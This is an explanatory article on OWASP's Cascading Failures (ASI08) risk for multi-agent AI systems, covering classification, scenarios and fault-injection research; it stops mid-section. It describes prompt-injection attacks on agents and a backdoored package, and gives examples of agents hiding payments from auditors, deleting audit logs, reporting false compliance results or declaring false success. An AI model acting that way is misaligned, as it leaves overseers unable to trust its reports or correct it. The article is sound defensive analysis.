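# Cascading Failures (ASI08) in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

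## The OWASP list and the idea of a cascading failure

Cascading Failures (ASI08) is the eighth entry in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks in software that relies on AI agents. An agent here is a program in which a language model plans and carries out steps with little or no human approval of each one. The entry concerns a single fault, such as a false statement by a model or a malicious document, that spreads from one component to others and does more damage as it spreads. Engineers who run large websites were dealing with cascading failures before AI agents existed, and much of the interest of ASI08 is in how far agents change the problem.

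### OWASP and its list for agents

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for short lists of security risks, which developers and security teams use to decide what to fix first. Its GenAI Security Project, an open community that writes guidance on generative AI, started with a Top 10 for applications that use large language models (LLMs). The project's Agentic Security Initiative published a catalogue of agent threats in early 2025 and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications at the end of that year.

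John Sotiropoulos chaired the work on the list and Keren Katz co-led it. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario report hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that announced the release, while OWASP (2025) counts input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies in its press release. An expert review board also evaluated the text. Its members include Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute in London, and staff of Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. The press release also lists the European Commission, although the release post lists only an adviser to the EU. *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by Sotiropoulos (2026), lists JPMorgan, Airbus and the UK's financial regulator among the organisations that took part in a wider consultation. Several of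 the companies involved sell agents or products that secure them, so they have both experience and a commercial interest.

OWASP's page for the document is dated 9 December 2025. The team released it the next day at OWASP's *GenAI Security Agentic Security Summit, Europe*, which drew about 400 people to London. The ASI08 entry comes from *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (Henderson and Nagpal, 2025), a draft that Diana Henderson posted to the project's public code repository on 20 September 2025.

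The ten entries are these:

| Number | Name | The risk |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent to a different goal |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials or permissions it should not have |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or outside agent that the system loads is malicious or compromised |
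| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory or working context distorts later decisions |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads across linked agents and grows |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust an agent's output too much |
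| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own |

Neither the press release nor the release post explains the order of the numbered entries, and neither mentions a vote, a score or a count of incidents. The press release singles out the first three entries, which may reflect a rough sense of priority. Beyond that, it seems safest to treat the numbers as labels and to infer very little from eighth place about how serious OWASP thinks cascading failures are.

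The release post gives more information about the evidence. It presents all ten entries as responses to past incidents and names a specific case for six of them. For goal hijacking, for example, it cites EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden instructions in an email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. For Cascading Failures, it names no case and has only a general sentence about false signals in automated pipelines.

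### A planner and an executor

A small example introduces most of the terms that the entry uses without explanation. Suppose an online shop uses two agents to handle refunds. The planner reads complaints and internal messages and decides what to do, and the executor carries out the planner's instructions. The executor does this with tools, which are functions that an agent can call, such as one that looks up an order and another that sends money. When the planner hands a job to the executor, it delegates, and two or more agents that work together in this way form a multi-agent system. The planner also has a persistent memory, which is the set of notes it keeps from one day to the next, for instance that the finance department has approved refunds for a faulty batch of kettles.

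Henderson and Nagpal's example of a fault is a hallucination. The planner's language model falsely states, without any basis, that finance has approved mass refunds. The executor accepts this and pays out thousands of them. An attacker could deliberately cause the same result with a prompt injection, such as text in a customer's email that the model treats as an instruction.

The executor in this example works as designed. It received a well-formed instruction from the planner, the only source it takes instructions from, and every payment went through. If the planner saved the nonexistent approval in its memory, it will base later plans on it too.

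Sotiropoulos also describes a looser arrangement, in which an agent uses standard protocols to connect over the internet to tools and agents that third parties run. The shop's owners know which two agents they have, but a planner connected this way might call programs that nobody at the shop has heard of.

### Cascading failure before agents

*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping large online services running (which Google calls site reliability engineering), defines a cascading failure as one "that grows over time as a result of positive feedback". Positive feedback means that the failure's effects make its cause worse.

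The usual cause is overload. In the chapter's example, a group of servers called cluster A handles 1,000 requests per second. A second group, cluster B, fails, and its traffic moves to A, which now receives 1,200. A's servers run out of processor time or memory, some of them crash, and A ends up handling well below 1,000 requests per second. If the load balancer, the program that spreads requests across servers, then sends the surplus elsewhere, other clusters fail in the same way. The whole sequence may take only a couple of minutes.

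Retries can also cause a cascading failure. Programs commonly repeat a failed request, since many failures are momentary. Suppose a server can handle 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100 of them. A second later those 100 return along with the next 10,100, so the server receives 10,200 and rejects 200. The number of retries keeps growing by 100 every second, and the server uses more and more of its resources on requests it will reject, so an excess of one per cent can bring it down.

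The effect multiplies when several layers of a system each retry on their own account. Say that a click in a web browser runs a script, the script calls a frontend server, the frontend calls a backend server, and the backend queries a database. The database is overloaded and returns errors. Each of the three layers above it makes four attempts, the original and three retries. The script therefore calls the frontend 4 times. Each of those calls leads the frontend to call the backend 4 times, which makes 16 calls, and each of the 16 leads to 4 database queries:

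4 × 4 × 4 = 64

One click has sent 64 queries to a database that was already overloaded. With *n* attempts at each of *k* layers, a single request can produce *n* to the power *k* attempts at the bottom, so a fourth layer with the same settings would raise the figure to 256. Four attempts is a modest setting for any one layer. The harm comes from combining the layers, and the engineers responsible for a single layer may never see the combined effect.

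To recover from such a failure, a service may need traffic to fall far below the level it used to handle. Google describes a service that ran well at 10,000 requests per second and began to collapse at 11,000. Reducing traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the collapse, because most of the servers are down or restarting, and each one that comes back immediately faces the full load. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests per second before the service can recover.

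### What the authors of ASI08 think is different

Henderson and Nagpal list three differences between a cascade among agents and a failure in ordinary software. A day after the first draft, they rewrote two of the three and dropped a claim that the blast radius, the share of a system that one fault can damage, is "significantly larger" with agents, for which they had given no measurement. The substance of the three differences stayed the same. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, a security vendor's summary of the published entry, lists them as errors that bypass human approval, errors that persist in saved state, and links to new tools or agents that form as the system runs.

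Human approval is the clearest of these. An agent's decision can directly trigger the next agent's action, with nobody checking in between. This is only partly convincing as a contrast with ordinary software, because no person approves a load balancer's choices either, and Google's clusters fail within minutes for that reason. The draft instead compares agents with chatbots, which write something for a person to read before anything happens, and that difference is real. Programs now pass each other judgements, such as whether finance has approved a refund, that a member of staff used to make or at least see. In its coverage of the published list, SC Media emphasises that compromises can spread faster than people can reason about them.

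Google's failures are also easier to detect. Servers crash, errors pile up, response times climb, and an engineer can set an alarm on any of these. The refund executor would trip none of those alarms. The draft touches on this difference only in its advice about monitoring, where it notes that agents can make decisions that are valid in form but wrong for the situation.

According to the revised draft, repairing the bad data may not end the problem, because agents may already have saved plans or goals derived from it. Ordinary software can also stay broken after the original trigger has gone, as *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes. In the paper's example, a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second receives 700. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600, requests start to fail, and retries double the load to 1,400. When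 the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so the service stays overloaded. The paper attributes 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to failures of this type.

Failures can persist in systems without agents too, but what persists is different. In a retry storm it is traffic, which operators can clear without understanding it, by cutting requests until the servers settle. In the refund case it is false information in a memory store, which may also have been copied into several half-finished plans. Restarting the agents would not remove it, so somebody has to find each copy and recognise it as false.

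The remaining difference, according to the draft, is that agents can connect to new tools, data sources and other agents while the system is running, and so form relationships that the designers never mapped. Poireault (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports a similar argument from a preprint on multi-agent security, that agents create openings for attack that nobody could see at design time when they discover tools and chain them together. Sotiropoulos co-wrote that preprint, so it is not independent support.

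Unmapped dependencies are not new. Google traces one outage from badly tuned memory clean-up in a frontend, through a shrinking cache, to a backend that runs out of processing power, and doubts that anyone would work out the full chain while it was happening. But the components were fixed, so an engineer with enough time could have mapped the dependencies. The same chapter advises against letting servers in one layer call each other, since loops in the path of a request can spread a failure. That advice is easy to follow when someone decides in advance which program may call which. When agents choose their own partners at run time, nobody makes that decision unless the operator imposes limits. This looks like the strongest of the three differences, though it applies only to systems that let agents choose their partners, which excludes the shop with its two fixed agents.

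### The list's standing in late 2026

The current edition of the list dates from December 2025, although its title includes the year 2026. It was still the version on OWASP's download page at the start of December 2026 (OWASP, 2025). The project has scheduled another London summit for 9 December 2026.

Two later publications build directly on the list. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative has published a two-way mapping between the ten entries and the requirements of AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents developed outside OWASP. The 2026 edition of the LLM Top 10 maps its own risks to the agentic ones. Other recent work covers related topics. Poireault (2026), in *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*, describes a June 2026 framework that organisations can use to compare how well they govern their agents with how widely they use them. In the same month, the Agentic Security Initiative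 set up an Agentic Research Council to connect academic work with practice, and the council's first topic is multi-agent security. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a November 2026 guide for builders and defenders, covers both single-agent and multi-agent systems.

The new LLM Top 10, released in early August 2026, also differs from the agentic list in method. OWASP (2026) says it draws on thousands of real-world AI security incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity and a member of the agentic review board, says this edition is the first to weigh the community's ranking against incident data. He says the two agree most clearly on Excessive Agency, the risk of giving a model more power to act than it needs, which now ranks third.

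Incident counts alone did not decide the order. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners again put prompt injection first, even though records show relatively few incidents of it. That can be reasonable, because incident records undercount attacks that victims fail to notice and harms that are only now becoming possible. Readers can at least see where expert opinion differs from the record. For the agentic list, OWASP used real incidents as illustrations and to prompt discussion, but it has not described a comparable weighing of the ten entries against data. Cascading Failures was therefore included mainly on the judgement of the people who wrote and reviewed the list.

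## What counts as ASI08 and how it relates to OWASP's other categories

The entry has little incident data behind it, so much of its usefulness depends on whether two people would agree that a given incident is ASI08. Fainstein's *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection* quotes the formal definition, which says a cascading failure occurs when a single fault, which may be a hallucination, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or poisoned memory, "propagates across autonomous agents and compounds into system-wide ...".

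### What the definition requires

A cascade has to start with a single fault, which can be accidental, such as a hallucination. Unrelated mistakes by several agents don't count as a cascade, even if they happen at the same time.

The fault must then spread from one agent to another. In the online shop, the planner's false belief that finance has approved refunds spreads when the executor acts on it. *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from the software security company Snyk, uses a looser condition, that the fault spreads "across agents, sessions, or domains". Under that wording, a single agent might qualify if it carries a false note from Monday's session into Tuesday's.

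To count as ASI08, the damage also has to grow as the fault spreads. If the planner wrongly approves one refund and the executor pays it, the fault has reached a second agent, but the shop has lost only the price of a kettle. If the planner writes one sentence wrongly approving a whole batch, the executor makes thousands of payments.

System-wide harm is the vaguest condition. Snyk looks for measurable fan-out, where one decision sets off many downstream tasks, and for impact beyond the original breach, but gives no figure for either. Each organisation therefore has to set its own threshold. Two wrong refunds would presumably fall below it and thousands would exceed it.

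Snyk and SecureFlag, a publisher of security training, both say that ASI08 covers the spread and growth of a problem, whatever its cause. If the problem stays with one agent or one input, Snyk puts it in the category for its origin, such as memory poisoning.

SecureFlag also lists effects that could help operators recognise a cascade. Jobs arrive faster than the system can process them (a queue storm), programs get stuck in retry loops, and many agents repeat the same harmful step. The failure may also spread between domains, such as from refunds to the warehouse, or between tenants (customers who share a service). A shop that rents its refund software could then lose money because of a false note from another shop.

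These effects don't prove that a cascade is under way, since a successful kettle sale also produces rapid fan-out, thousands of near-identical jobs and a long queue. Some cascades may show none of them. SecureFlag warns that a fault can spread unnoticed when every action follows the usual workflow and so looks normal.

### One false record under several labels

Suppose the shop installs a third-party tool that looks up product recalls. Attackers break into the tool maker's systems and ship an update that returns a false record that the manufacturer has recalled a batch of kettles and will reimburse all refunds. At this point the incident is ASI04, a supply chain compromise, because the shop has loaded a malicious component. Removing that component would end the incident.

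But the planner saves the record in its persistent memory, which makes this a case of ASI06, memory poisoning, and removing the tool no longer helps. *Agentic AI* (2025), the latest version of OWASP's older threat catalogue, also counts corrupting short-term memory as poisoning.

Next the planner tells the executor to refund the batch. The planner sent this message and nobody altered it, so ASI07, insecure communication between agents, doesn't apply. A digital signature would only confirm that the message is authentic. ASI07 would apply if the attackers had ignored the recall tool and forged an instruction in the planner's name.

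Suppose the shop has since added a stock agent and a customer-service agent. The executor pays 4,000 refunds. The stock agent treats the refunds as evidence of a defect and withdraws the kettles from sale. The customer-service agent responds to both by emailing every buyer, inviting them to claim, which leads to more refunds. ASI08 now applies as well, and it is the only label that describes what happened to the stock and customer-service agents, which never used the recall tool.

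ASI10 (rogue agents) does not apply because all four agents are still trying to serve the shop, though they are acting on false information. If the planner started hiding payments from the shop's auditors, that behaviour would fall under ASI10.

The boundaries are less clear in some of OWASP's own examples. Its older threat T13, also about rogue agents, includes "infectious backdoors", where one compromised agent passes malicious logic to others. Such an incident would be ASI10 and, if it spread far enough, ASI08 too. Under memory poisoning, OWASP describes an attacker who corrupts the refund policies in a memory shared by several customer-service agents. Strictly speaking, these agents do not pass the fault to one another, since they all read it from the same place. It still seems right to add ASI08 once several act on it, because one fault has then caused harm through many agents.

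### What changed during the drafting review

The first draft did not separate these categories clearly. In the September 2025 discussion on OWASP's public repository, a reviewer asked why a passage on memory poisoning did not belong under ASI06, and why one on contaminated supply chains did not belong under ASI04. Henderson and Nagpal rewrote both passages within two days of posting the draft.

The original memory passage dealt mostly with how attackers plant malicious context in an agent's memory. The new one assumes the memory is already corrupted and describes how errors reach other agents as the first agent keeps planning and delegating. Similarly, the supply chain passage, which had covered backdoored agents and adapters that spread through software repositories, now also covers the downstream agents that act on corrupted instructions.

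That round of edits did not change a passage called "Inter-Agent Communication Poisoning", which sounds like ASI07. In its example, an agent hallucinates an instruction and tells a maintenance agent to reboot or shut down services, and other agents then react to misleading status reports. Despite its title, the example fits ASI08 because nobody forges or intercepts anything.

A contributor to the discussion also noted that cascades can begin without an attacker. The revised draft says a misstep can spread "even when no outside component was originally compromised", and its one-line summary refers to a "compromised or malfunctioning agent". But all five of its example scenarios begin with an attack, so readers could think accidents are a side issue.

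### The older threats, T5 and T8

OWASP's older catalogue numbers its threats from T1 to T17. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that the team aligned version 1.1 of the catalogue with the Top 10. According to Adversa AI, a security company, ASI08 maps to two threats in the catalogue, T5 (Cascading Hallucination Attacks) and T8 (Repudiation and Untraceability).

OWASP defines T5 as attacks that "exploit an AI's tendency to generate contextually plausible but false information", which can then spread through systems and disrupt decisions. A single agent reinforces the false information when it reflects on its own output or recalls it from memory, and multiple agents reinforce it by passing it back and forth. In OWASP's example, an agent misreads a suspicious financial transaction as legitimate, and other agents then validate the mistake and act on it.

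ASI08 covers more kinds of fault than T5. A corrupted tool or a malicious input can start a cascade, whether or not any model hallucinates. The new name also drops the word "attacks", which was a poor fit even for T5 because OWASP's example needs no attacker. But ASI08 is narrower in one respect, because the definition Fainstein quotes requires the fault to cross between agents, while T5 explicitly includes a lone agent that reinforces its own error.

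T8 concerns actions that "cannot be traced back or accounted for" because of poor logging or opaque decisions. Its connection to cascades is less obvious. Missing records make a fault harder to stop, although they do not make it spread. Snyk gives a good example.

In Snyk's example, four agents manage a company's cloud servers. An update to a cost-reporting service changes the units in its data, so the planning agent reads processor use as 3 to 8 per cent instead of 30 to 80. It saves the conclusion that the servers are nearly idle and proposes to cut capacity. A bulk-approval policy approves the plan as a low-risk saving. The deployment agent shuts servers down, and the security agent finds no rule against it. The monitoring agent then reports success because there are fewer alerts, but alerts have fallen only because the components that send them have stopped working. Hours later, customers'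 applications begin to time out.

The logs of such an incident may contain only permitted actions. Finding the wrong units requires a record of which agent reached which conclusion, and from what data. Without that record, as Snyk points out, operators cannot identify the original defect or work out which later actions to undo. They also cannot tell whether a thousand bad actions came from one fault or many, so they may be unable to apply the definition of ASI08.

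### Links to the LLM Top 10

Henderson and Nagpal also connect cascades to three risks in the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM Top 10, and PointGuard AI gives the same three links for the published entry. The 2026 edition has renumbered two of them:

| Risk | 2025 number | 2026 number | Role in a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | Gives an agent a false instruction |
| Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 | Corrupts information that later decisions rely on |
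| Excessive Agency | LLM06 | LLM03 | Lets an agent act on the fault without approval |

The old numbers are now easy to misread. Invicti and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* both show that LLM04 is Supply Chain and LLM06 is Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 list. Either could plausibly start a cascade, so a reader who looks up an old reference in the new list might not notice the mistake. Invicti also reports that the 2026 description of prompt injection now covers persistent memory and the blast radius of agents, which brings it closer to ASI08.

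The choice of three is a little odd because it leaves out Misinformation (LLM09 in 2025 and LLM07 in 2026). OWASP ties T5 to that risk, and hallucination is the first fault mentioned in the definition of ASI08. The draft linked cascades to all ten LLM risks, which was more complete but not very informative, since almost any flaw can start a cascade.

### Whether spread deserves its own category

The argument for a separate entry starts from a premise that seems hard to dispute, which is that the same fault can stay small or do great harm depending on the system around it. If the shop's executor checks every batch refund against the finance department's ledger, the false recall record leads to one rejected request instead of 4,000 payments. *OWASP ASI08 Explained*, a guide from the security firm Zealynx, likewise attributes cascades to workflows that lack isolation, throttling or a safe way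 to degrade.

The argument also depends on containment requiring different controls from prevention, which is mostly true. OWASP recommends digital signatures for software components, validation of what goes into memory, and cryptographic authentication of messages between agents. These all check what comes in. They do little about a hallucination by a trusted planner, which starts inside the system and travels in authentic messages. A cap on refunds per hour would limit the damage wherever the false approval came from.

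Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM Top 10, makes a broader version of this case in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition. He argues that security must assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and must put enforceable limits on what it can access, decide and do. However, some controls can both prevent an error and limit its spread. OWASP's advice on T5 includes a second check on AI-generated information before anyone uses it in a critical decision, which can keep a false claim out of one agent and stop it from reaching the next.

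The main reason to give cascading failures their own entry, instead of putting advice on containment under each of the others, is that otherwise there may be nobody responsible for how agents affect one another. One team might secure the supply chain, another the memory and a third the messages. Snyk's cloud example has the same gap in responsibility among the agents themselves, since none of them is assigned to check whether a conclusion fits with the rest of the system's information.

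Critics could object that a cascading failure is an outcome, and that a list for developers should name weaknesses they can fix. Lakera's *The Progressive Breach Model Behind the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives this objection some support by placing cascading failures at the end of a breach, after an attacker has changed an agent's intent, gained power through its tools and credentials, and spread to other agents. The draft's references to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws, also give it some support. They include hard-coded credentials and improper authorisation, but nothing specifically about missing containment between agents.

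The objection to the title is fair, and a name such as "missing fault containment" might have avoided it. But the weaknesses behind the title are real, and an auditor can look for them before anything goes wrong. During the review, Henderson and Nagpal added two to their list of common vulnerabilities: excessive trust in agents' outputs, and a lack of oversight and fail-safes.

A company could also count incidents twice. If it records 40 cases of memory poisoning, 10 of which spread, it could report 50 incidents instead of 40. The simplest remedy is to count each incident once, under its origin, and record separately whether it spread. If the origin fits no other entry, ASI08 can be the main label. Double counting would matter more if OWASP began to rank the agentic list with incident data, as it now does for the LLM list.

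The objection that ASI08 is ordinary reliability engineering has more force. Google's overloaded clusters are a clear counterexample to Adversa AI's claim that errors usually stay local in traditional software, unlike in agents. Snyk accepts that distributed systems have had cascades for decades but considers the agent version more dangerous because of its speed and autonomy, though fast cascades are not new.

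Adversa AI argues more convincingly that natural language weakens the boundaries between components. A payment program that expects a number will normally reject a paragraph, but an agent can read a badly mistaken paragraph and carry on. Deliberate attacks also pose a different problem from random faults, because an attacker can choose the input that will spread furthest. The draft cites Google's chapter among its references, and the engineering methods still apply, but they need additions.

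### Four test cases

**Corrupted memory in one agent** is ASI06. For example, the planner saves a false approval, and the executor's checks reject every refund that follows from it. If the planner tries again each morning for a month, the case might count as ASI08 under Snyk's description, which mentions sessions, but not under the formal definition. The remedy is still to clean the planner's memory.

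Suppose the shop instead merges the planner and executor into one agent, which then pays 4,000 refunds because of the false approval. The loss is the same, but no fault has passed between agents, so a strict reader would not call it ASI08. The label depends partly on how the developers divided up the work, which is a weakness in the definition.

**One agent keeps retrying.** The executor calls a payment service, receives an error and repeats the call all night. SecureFlag's list includes retry loops, but a loop between one agent and one service is an ordinary fault. It becomes a cascade if the retries overload the service and other agents act on the errors. For example, the customer-service agent might interpret missing payments as rejected claims and tell thousands of customers they will get nothing.

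Suppose two agents each work as designed. A pricing agent cuts the price of kettles by 10 per cent whenever the warehouse holds too many. An inventory agent raises its next order by 20 per cent whenever the price falls, because cheaper kettles usually sell faster. A slow week leaves a surplus, so the price falls and the order grows, but sales don't keep up and the cycle repeats. After five rounds, the price has fallen from £40 to £23.62 and the order has grown from 1,000 kettles to 2,488.

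Fainstein and PointGuard AI both include feedback loops of this sort in ASI08, but it is hard to identify a single fault, because a slow week is not a fault and each agent's rule is sensible by itself. A summary of the entry by the security company Tenable (2025) uses the phrase "error or false signal", which fits better, since the inventory agent wrongly treats a price cut as a sign that it needs more stock. It is probably most useful to treat the clash between the two rules as the fault. Limits on price changes and order sizes would stop the loop, and no other entry on the list clearly covers it.

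Amazon traced the AWS outage of October 2025 to the automation that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, its database service. One program, the DNS Planner, draws up plans for directing traffic, and several copies of another, the DNS Enactor, apply them. A delayed Enactor overwrote a new plan with an old one. A second Enactor then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the database with no address. Other Amazon services that depended on the database then failed too. When the database came back, the system that manages Amazon's rental servers had so much work to catch up on that it collapsed, and engineers had to limit incoming work before it could recover.

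The Amazon outage meets every condition in the definition except one. A single fault spread, grew and did harm across the system, but the programs were conventional automation with no language model. The outage is therefore outside ASI08, even though it had a planner, executors and no human approval between them. It would have counted if the planner had been a language model in the same sequence of events.

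## How a fault spreads: OWASP's patterns and scenarios, and the evidence

The published entry gives seven patterns, or common ways for a fault to pass between agents, and seven example scenarios. Four come almost directly from the draft by Henderson and Nagpal: planner-executor coupling, corrupted memory, poisoned messages, and tool misuse combined with excessive privileges. The draft's pattern on contaminated supply chains became one about tainted updates. Weakening oversight and feedback loops replaced excessive trust in agents' outputs and missing fail-safes. The new list describes the spread of faults better, but an auditor may find it harder to use, since a missing kill switch is easier to spot than gradually weakening oversight.

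### The seven patterns

In planner-executor coupling, as in the refund example, the executor carries out the plan with no check in between, so any error in the plan becomes an action. Software that coordinates agents can also start many executors from one plan. Adversa AI points out that a single faulty planning step can then set off dozens of wrong actions in parallel.

Poisoned messages spread a fault between agents that aren't related as planner and executor. In PointGuard AI's summary, one poisoned update causes other agents to act on false alerts or instructions to reboot. Unintended trust can carry the fault further. If agent A relies on B and B relies on C, then A also relies on C, possibly without any record that C exists. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that an error "gains authority each time an agent relays it". For example,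 C might report that a server has probably failed, and B might shorten this to "the server has failed". A then receives a definite statement from a trusted source and shuts the server down.

Tool misuse spreads when an agent has more access than its task requires. Suppose the online shop's customer-service agent has a credential for the finance system so it can look up payments. It mistakenly exports every customer's bank details to a folder that other agents read, and a marketing agent copies them into a mailing list. The marketing agent never had access to the finance system, but it now has the data and may pass it on.

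Corrupted memory spreads a fault over time because later plans rely on the same false entry. Adversa AI distinguishes cascades that finish within seconds from those that build up over days or weeks. Operators may mistake the slow ones for an ordinary decline in performance. An attacker can also plant an entry that has no effect until a certain date or event.

When an update is tainted, the orchestrator (the program that coordinates the agents) installs it on every connected agent, so they can all go wrong at about the same time. Checks on the messages between agents would do little to prevent this, because each agent receives the fault from the orchestrator rather than from another agent.

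Human oversight can weaken after a long run of good results, as reviewers start to approve changes in bulk or relax a policy. Unchecked changes then build up across the system. A cascade can also weaken oversight by producing more approval requests than reviewers can read.

The last pattern is the feedback loop, as in the earlier case of the pricing and inventory agents. The danger depends on how much each round multiplies the error, so two agents that use each other's outputs are not necessarily a problem. If an error starts at size *e* and each round multiplies it by *g*, its size after *n* rounds is *e* × *gⁿ*. Over seven rounds, the error nearly doubles if *g* is 1.1, but it shrinks by about half if *g* is 0.9, and the loop corrects itself.

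### "Finance approved mass refunds"

The draft describes the refund example in only one sentence, but the shop can illustrate the missing steps. Suppose the planner reads complaints about a batch of kettles and a message saying that finance is reviewing the matter. Its language model writes "Finance approved mass refunds". The planner then finds 4,000 orders at £40 each and sends them to the executor.

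| Step | What the component receives | Why the step looks valid | A check that could expose the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner writes a plan | Complaints, and a message about a review | An approval would fit both | Look for the approval in finance's own records |
| The planner sends out the jobs | Its note of the approval, and 4,000 order numbers | The plan follows correctly from the note | Compare the total, £160,000, with what the planner may authorise |
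| The executor issues refunds | An order number, an amount and an instruction | The order exists, the customer paid £40, and the planner may request refunds | Keep a running total across all the jobs |
| The payment service sends the money | A request with the executor's credentials | The credentials are genuine and the account has enough money | Question the sudden rise in refunds |
| The planner resumes work the next day | Its saved note, and 4,000 completed payments | The payments seem to confirm the approval | Trace the note back to its source |

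Each refund looks normal at every step, so a check can detect the fault only by using information from outside the chain, such as the finance records, or by examining all the refunds together. Having a second agent review the plan would help little if that agent read only the planner's note. Checking the finance records would stop the plan before any money moved, while a running total would stop it only after some refunds had gone out.

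By the second day, the false approval has also produced 4,000 apparent signs of an approved refund programme, which an agent looking for such evidence will find.

A check can also fail because it examines the wrong thing. In an example from Adversa AI, a customer asks to transfer $100 and the planning agent changes this to $1,000. The compliance agent has a $500 limit, but it checks the original $100 request and approves the transfer. The risk agent accepts that approval, and $1,000 leaves the account without either agent comparing it with the amount the customer requested.

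### The trading scenario

In OWASP's trading scenario, the fault also changes the rules that a later check will apply. Henderson and Nagpal describe a firm whose four agents handle market analysis, risk assessment, position management and execution. An attacker hides instructions in a financial news feed. The market analysis agent reads the feed and sends false information about market sentiment to the risk assessment agent, which adjusts its models and raises the limits on how much the firm may hold. The position management agent approves larger trades under the new limits, and the execution agent places them without human approval.

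The firm also has compliance monitoring, which reports no violations. If the risk agent raises the limit for one company's shares from $10 million to $40 million and the firm buys $35 million worth, the monitor finds nothing wrong, even though the purchase is $25 million over the morning's limit. The monitor is working as designed. It compares trades with the current limit and doesn't check whether there was a good reason to change that limit.

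In Adversa AI's version, a hallucination by the market analysis agent leads to the same outcome, so the scenario doesn't require an attacker. Both versions rely on the firm letting an agent raise its own trading limits. If a person had to approve such changes, the failure might stop at the second agent, so the scenario is a good argument for protecting limits as carefully as trades.

### What the other scenarios add

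In the healthcare scenario, a malicious update corrupts the drug interaction data that a hospital's pharmacy agent uses. A treatment agent changes its protocols to match, and a care coordination agent sends them to other hospitals, where local agents adopt them without human review. Correcting the original data would not remove the unsafe protocols from the other hospitals.

In the cloud scenario, a compromised planning agent includes unauthorised access permissions in its resource plans. The security configuration agent trusts the plans and applies the permissions, which creates a backdoor.

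In the security operations scenario, an attacker steals credentials that several agents share. The detection agent then marks real alerts as false, the response agent disables controls and deletes audit logs, and the compliance agent reports clean figures. This is a slightly awkward example of a cascade because the shared credentials could let the attacker control several agents directly, without any fault passing between them.

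In the manufacturing scenario, false inspection reports enter a quality control agent's memory and persist there, so the agent approves defective products and rejects good ones over many production cycles. Agents that manage stock and schedules then plan around the false results.

Two further scenarios are not in the September draft. The first is the auto-remediation loop, which PointGuard AI names among the published examples. An agent that repairs faults suppresses alerts. A planning agent takes the drop in alerts as a success, as the monitoring agent did in Snyk's cloud example, and extends the automation. In the second, agents that defend a network react to a false report of an attack. Adversa AI describes them causing an outage by shutting down systems, disconnecting networks and blocking traffic.

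All seven scenarios are invented. They show how a fault could spread under certain assumptions and are useful for planning tests, but they don't show how often such failures happen. Adversa AI lists the mistaken transfer and its own version of the price spiral as real-world examples, although neither includes a company name or a date, and the price spiral is introduced as a hypothetical.

### The search for a real case

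Sotiropoulos and colleagues call the ten entries "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters", but they name no incident for ASI08 in their release post. Attacks on agents in general have been better documented since then. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that OWASP's 2026 review of the field links published vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports to nearly every category of agentic risk. Of the 53 projects it tracks, 28 are coding agents.

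One of the incidents resembles the tainted-update pattern. In March 2026, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. This is a supply chain compromise (ASI04), and it shows how quickly one bad release can reach many systems. The download count doesn't show whether affected agents went on to mislead or damage others, which an investigator would need to establish to count the incident as ASI08 as well.

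Incident databases may eventually help identify cascading failures. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index with over 7,000 entries, maps each one to OWASP's categories. Entries labeled ASI08 would be a good place to start looking, but the label shows only how somebody classified the incident. Logs that show the first fault, how it spread from one agent to the next, and how the damage grew would be stronger evidence.

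### Injecting faults on purpose

Researchers can observe spread more directly by creating the fault themselves. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems, each running on two language models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They altered agents' instructions, rewrote their outputs, or redirected and duplicated their messages. To simulate a hallucination, for example, they replaced a true fact with a plausible false one, or turned a "likely" claim into a definite one.

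The three systems differed in design and task. MetaGPT passes a programming task along a fixed sequence of agents and attempted 164 coding problems. Table-Critic has a judge agent that can send a faulty answer back for correction, and it answered 400 questions about tables. Camel has two agents that take turns and attempted 251 tasks in a simulated online shop.

The main measure is a robustness score:

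robustness = tasks completed with the fault ÷ tasks completed without it

MetaGPT with GPT-5 normally solved nearly all of its coding problems, but it solved only 45 per cent after an injected hallucination. With DeepSeek-V3, it solved 23 per cent after the injection.

The contrast between the linear and iterative designs is large for some faults and much smaller for others:

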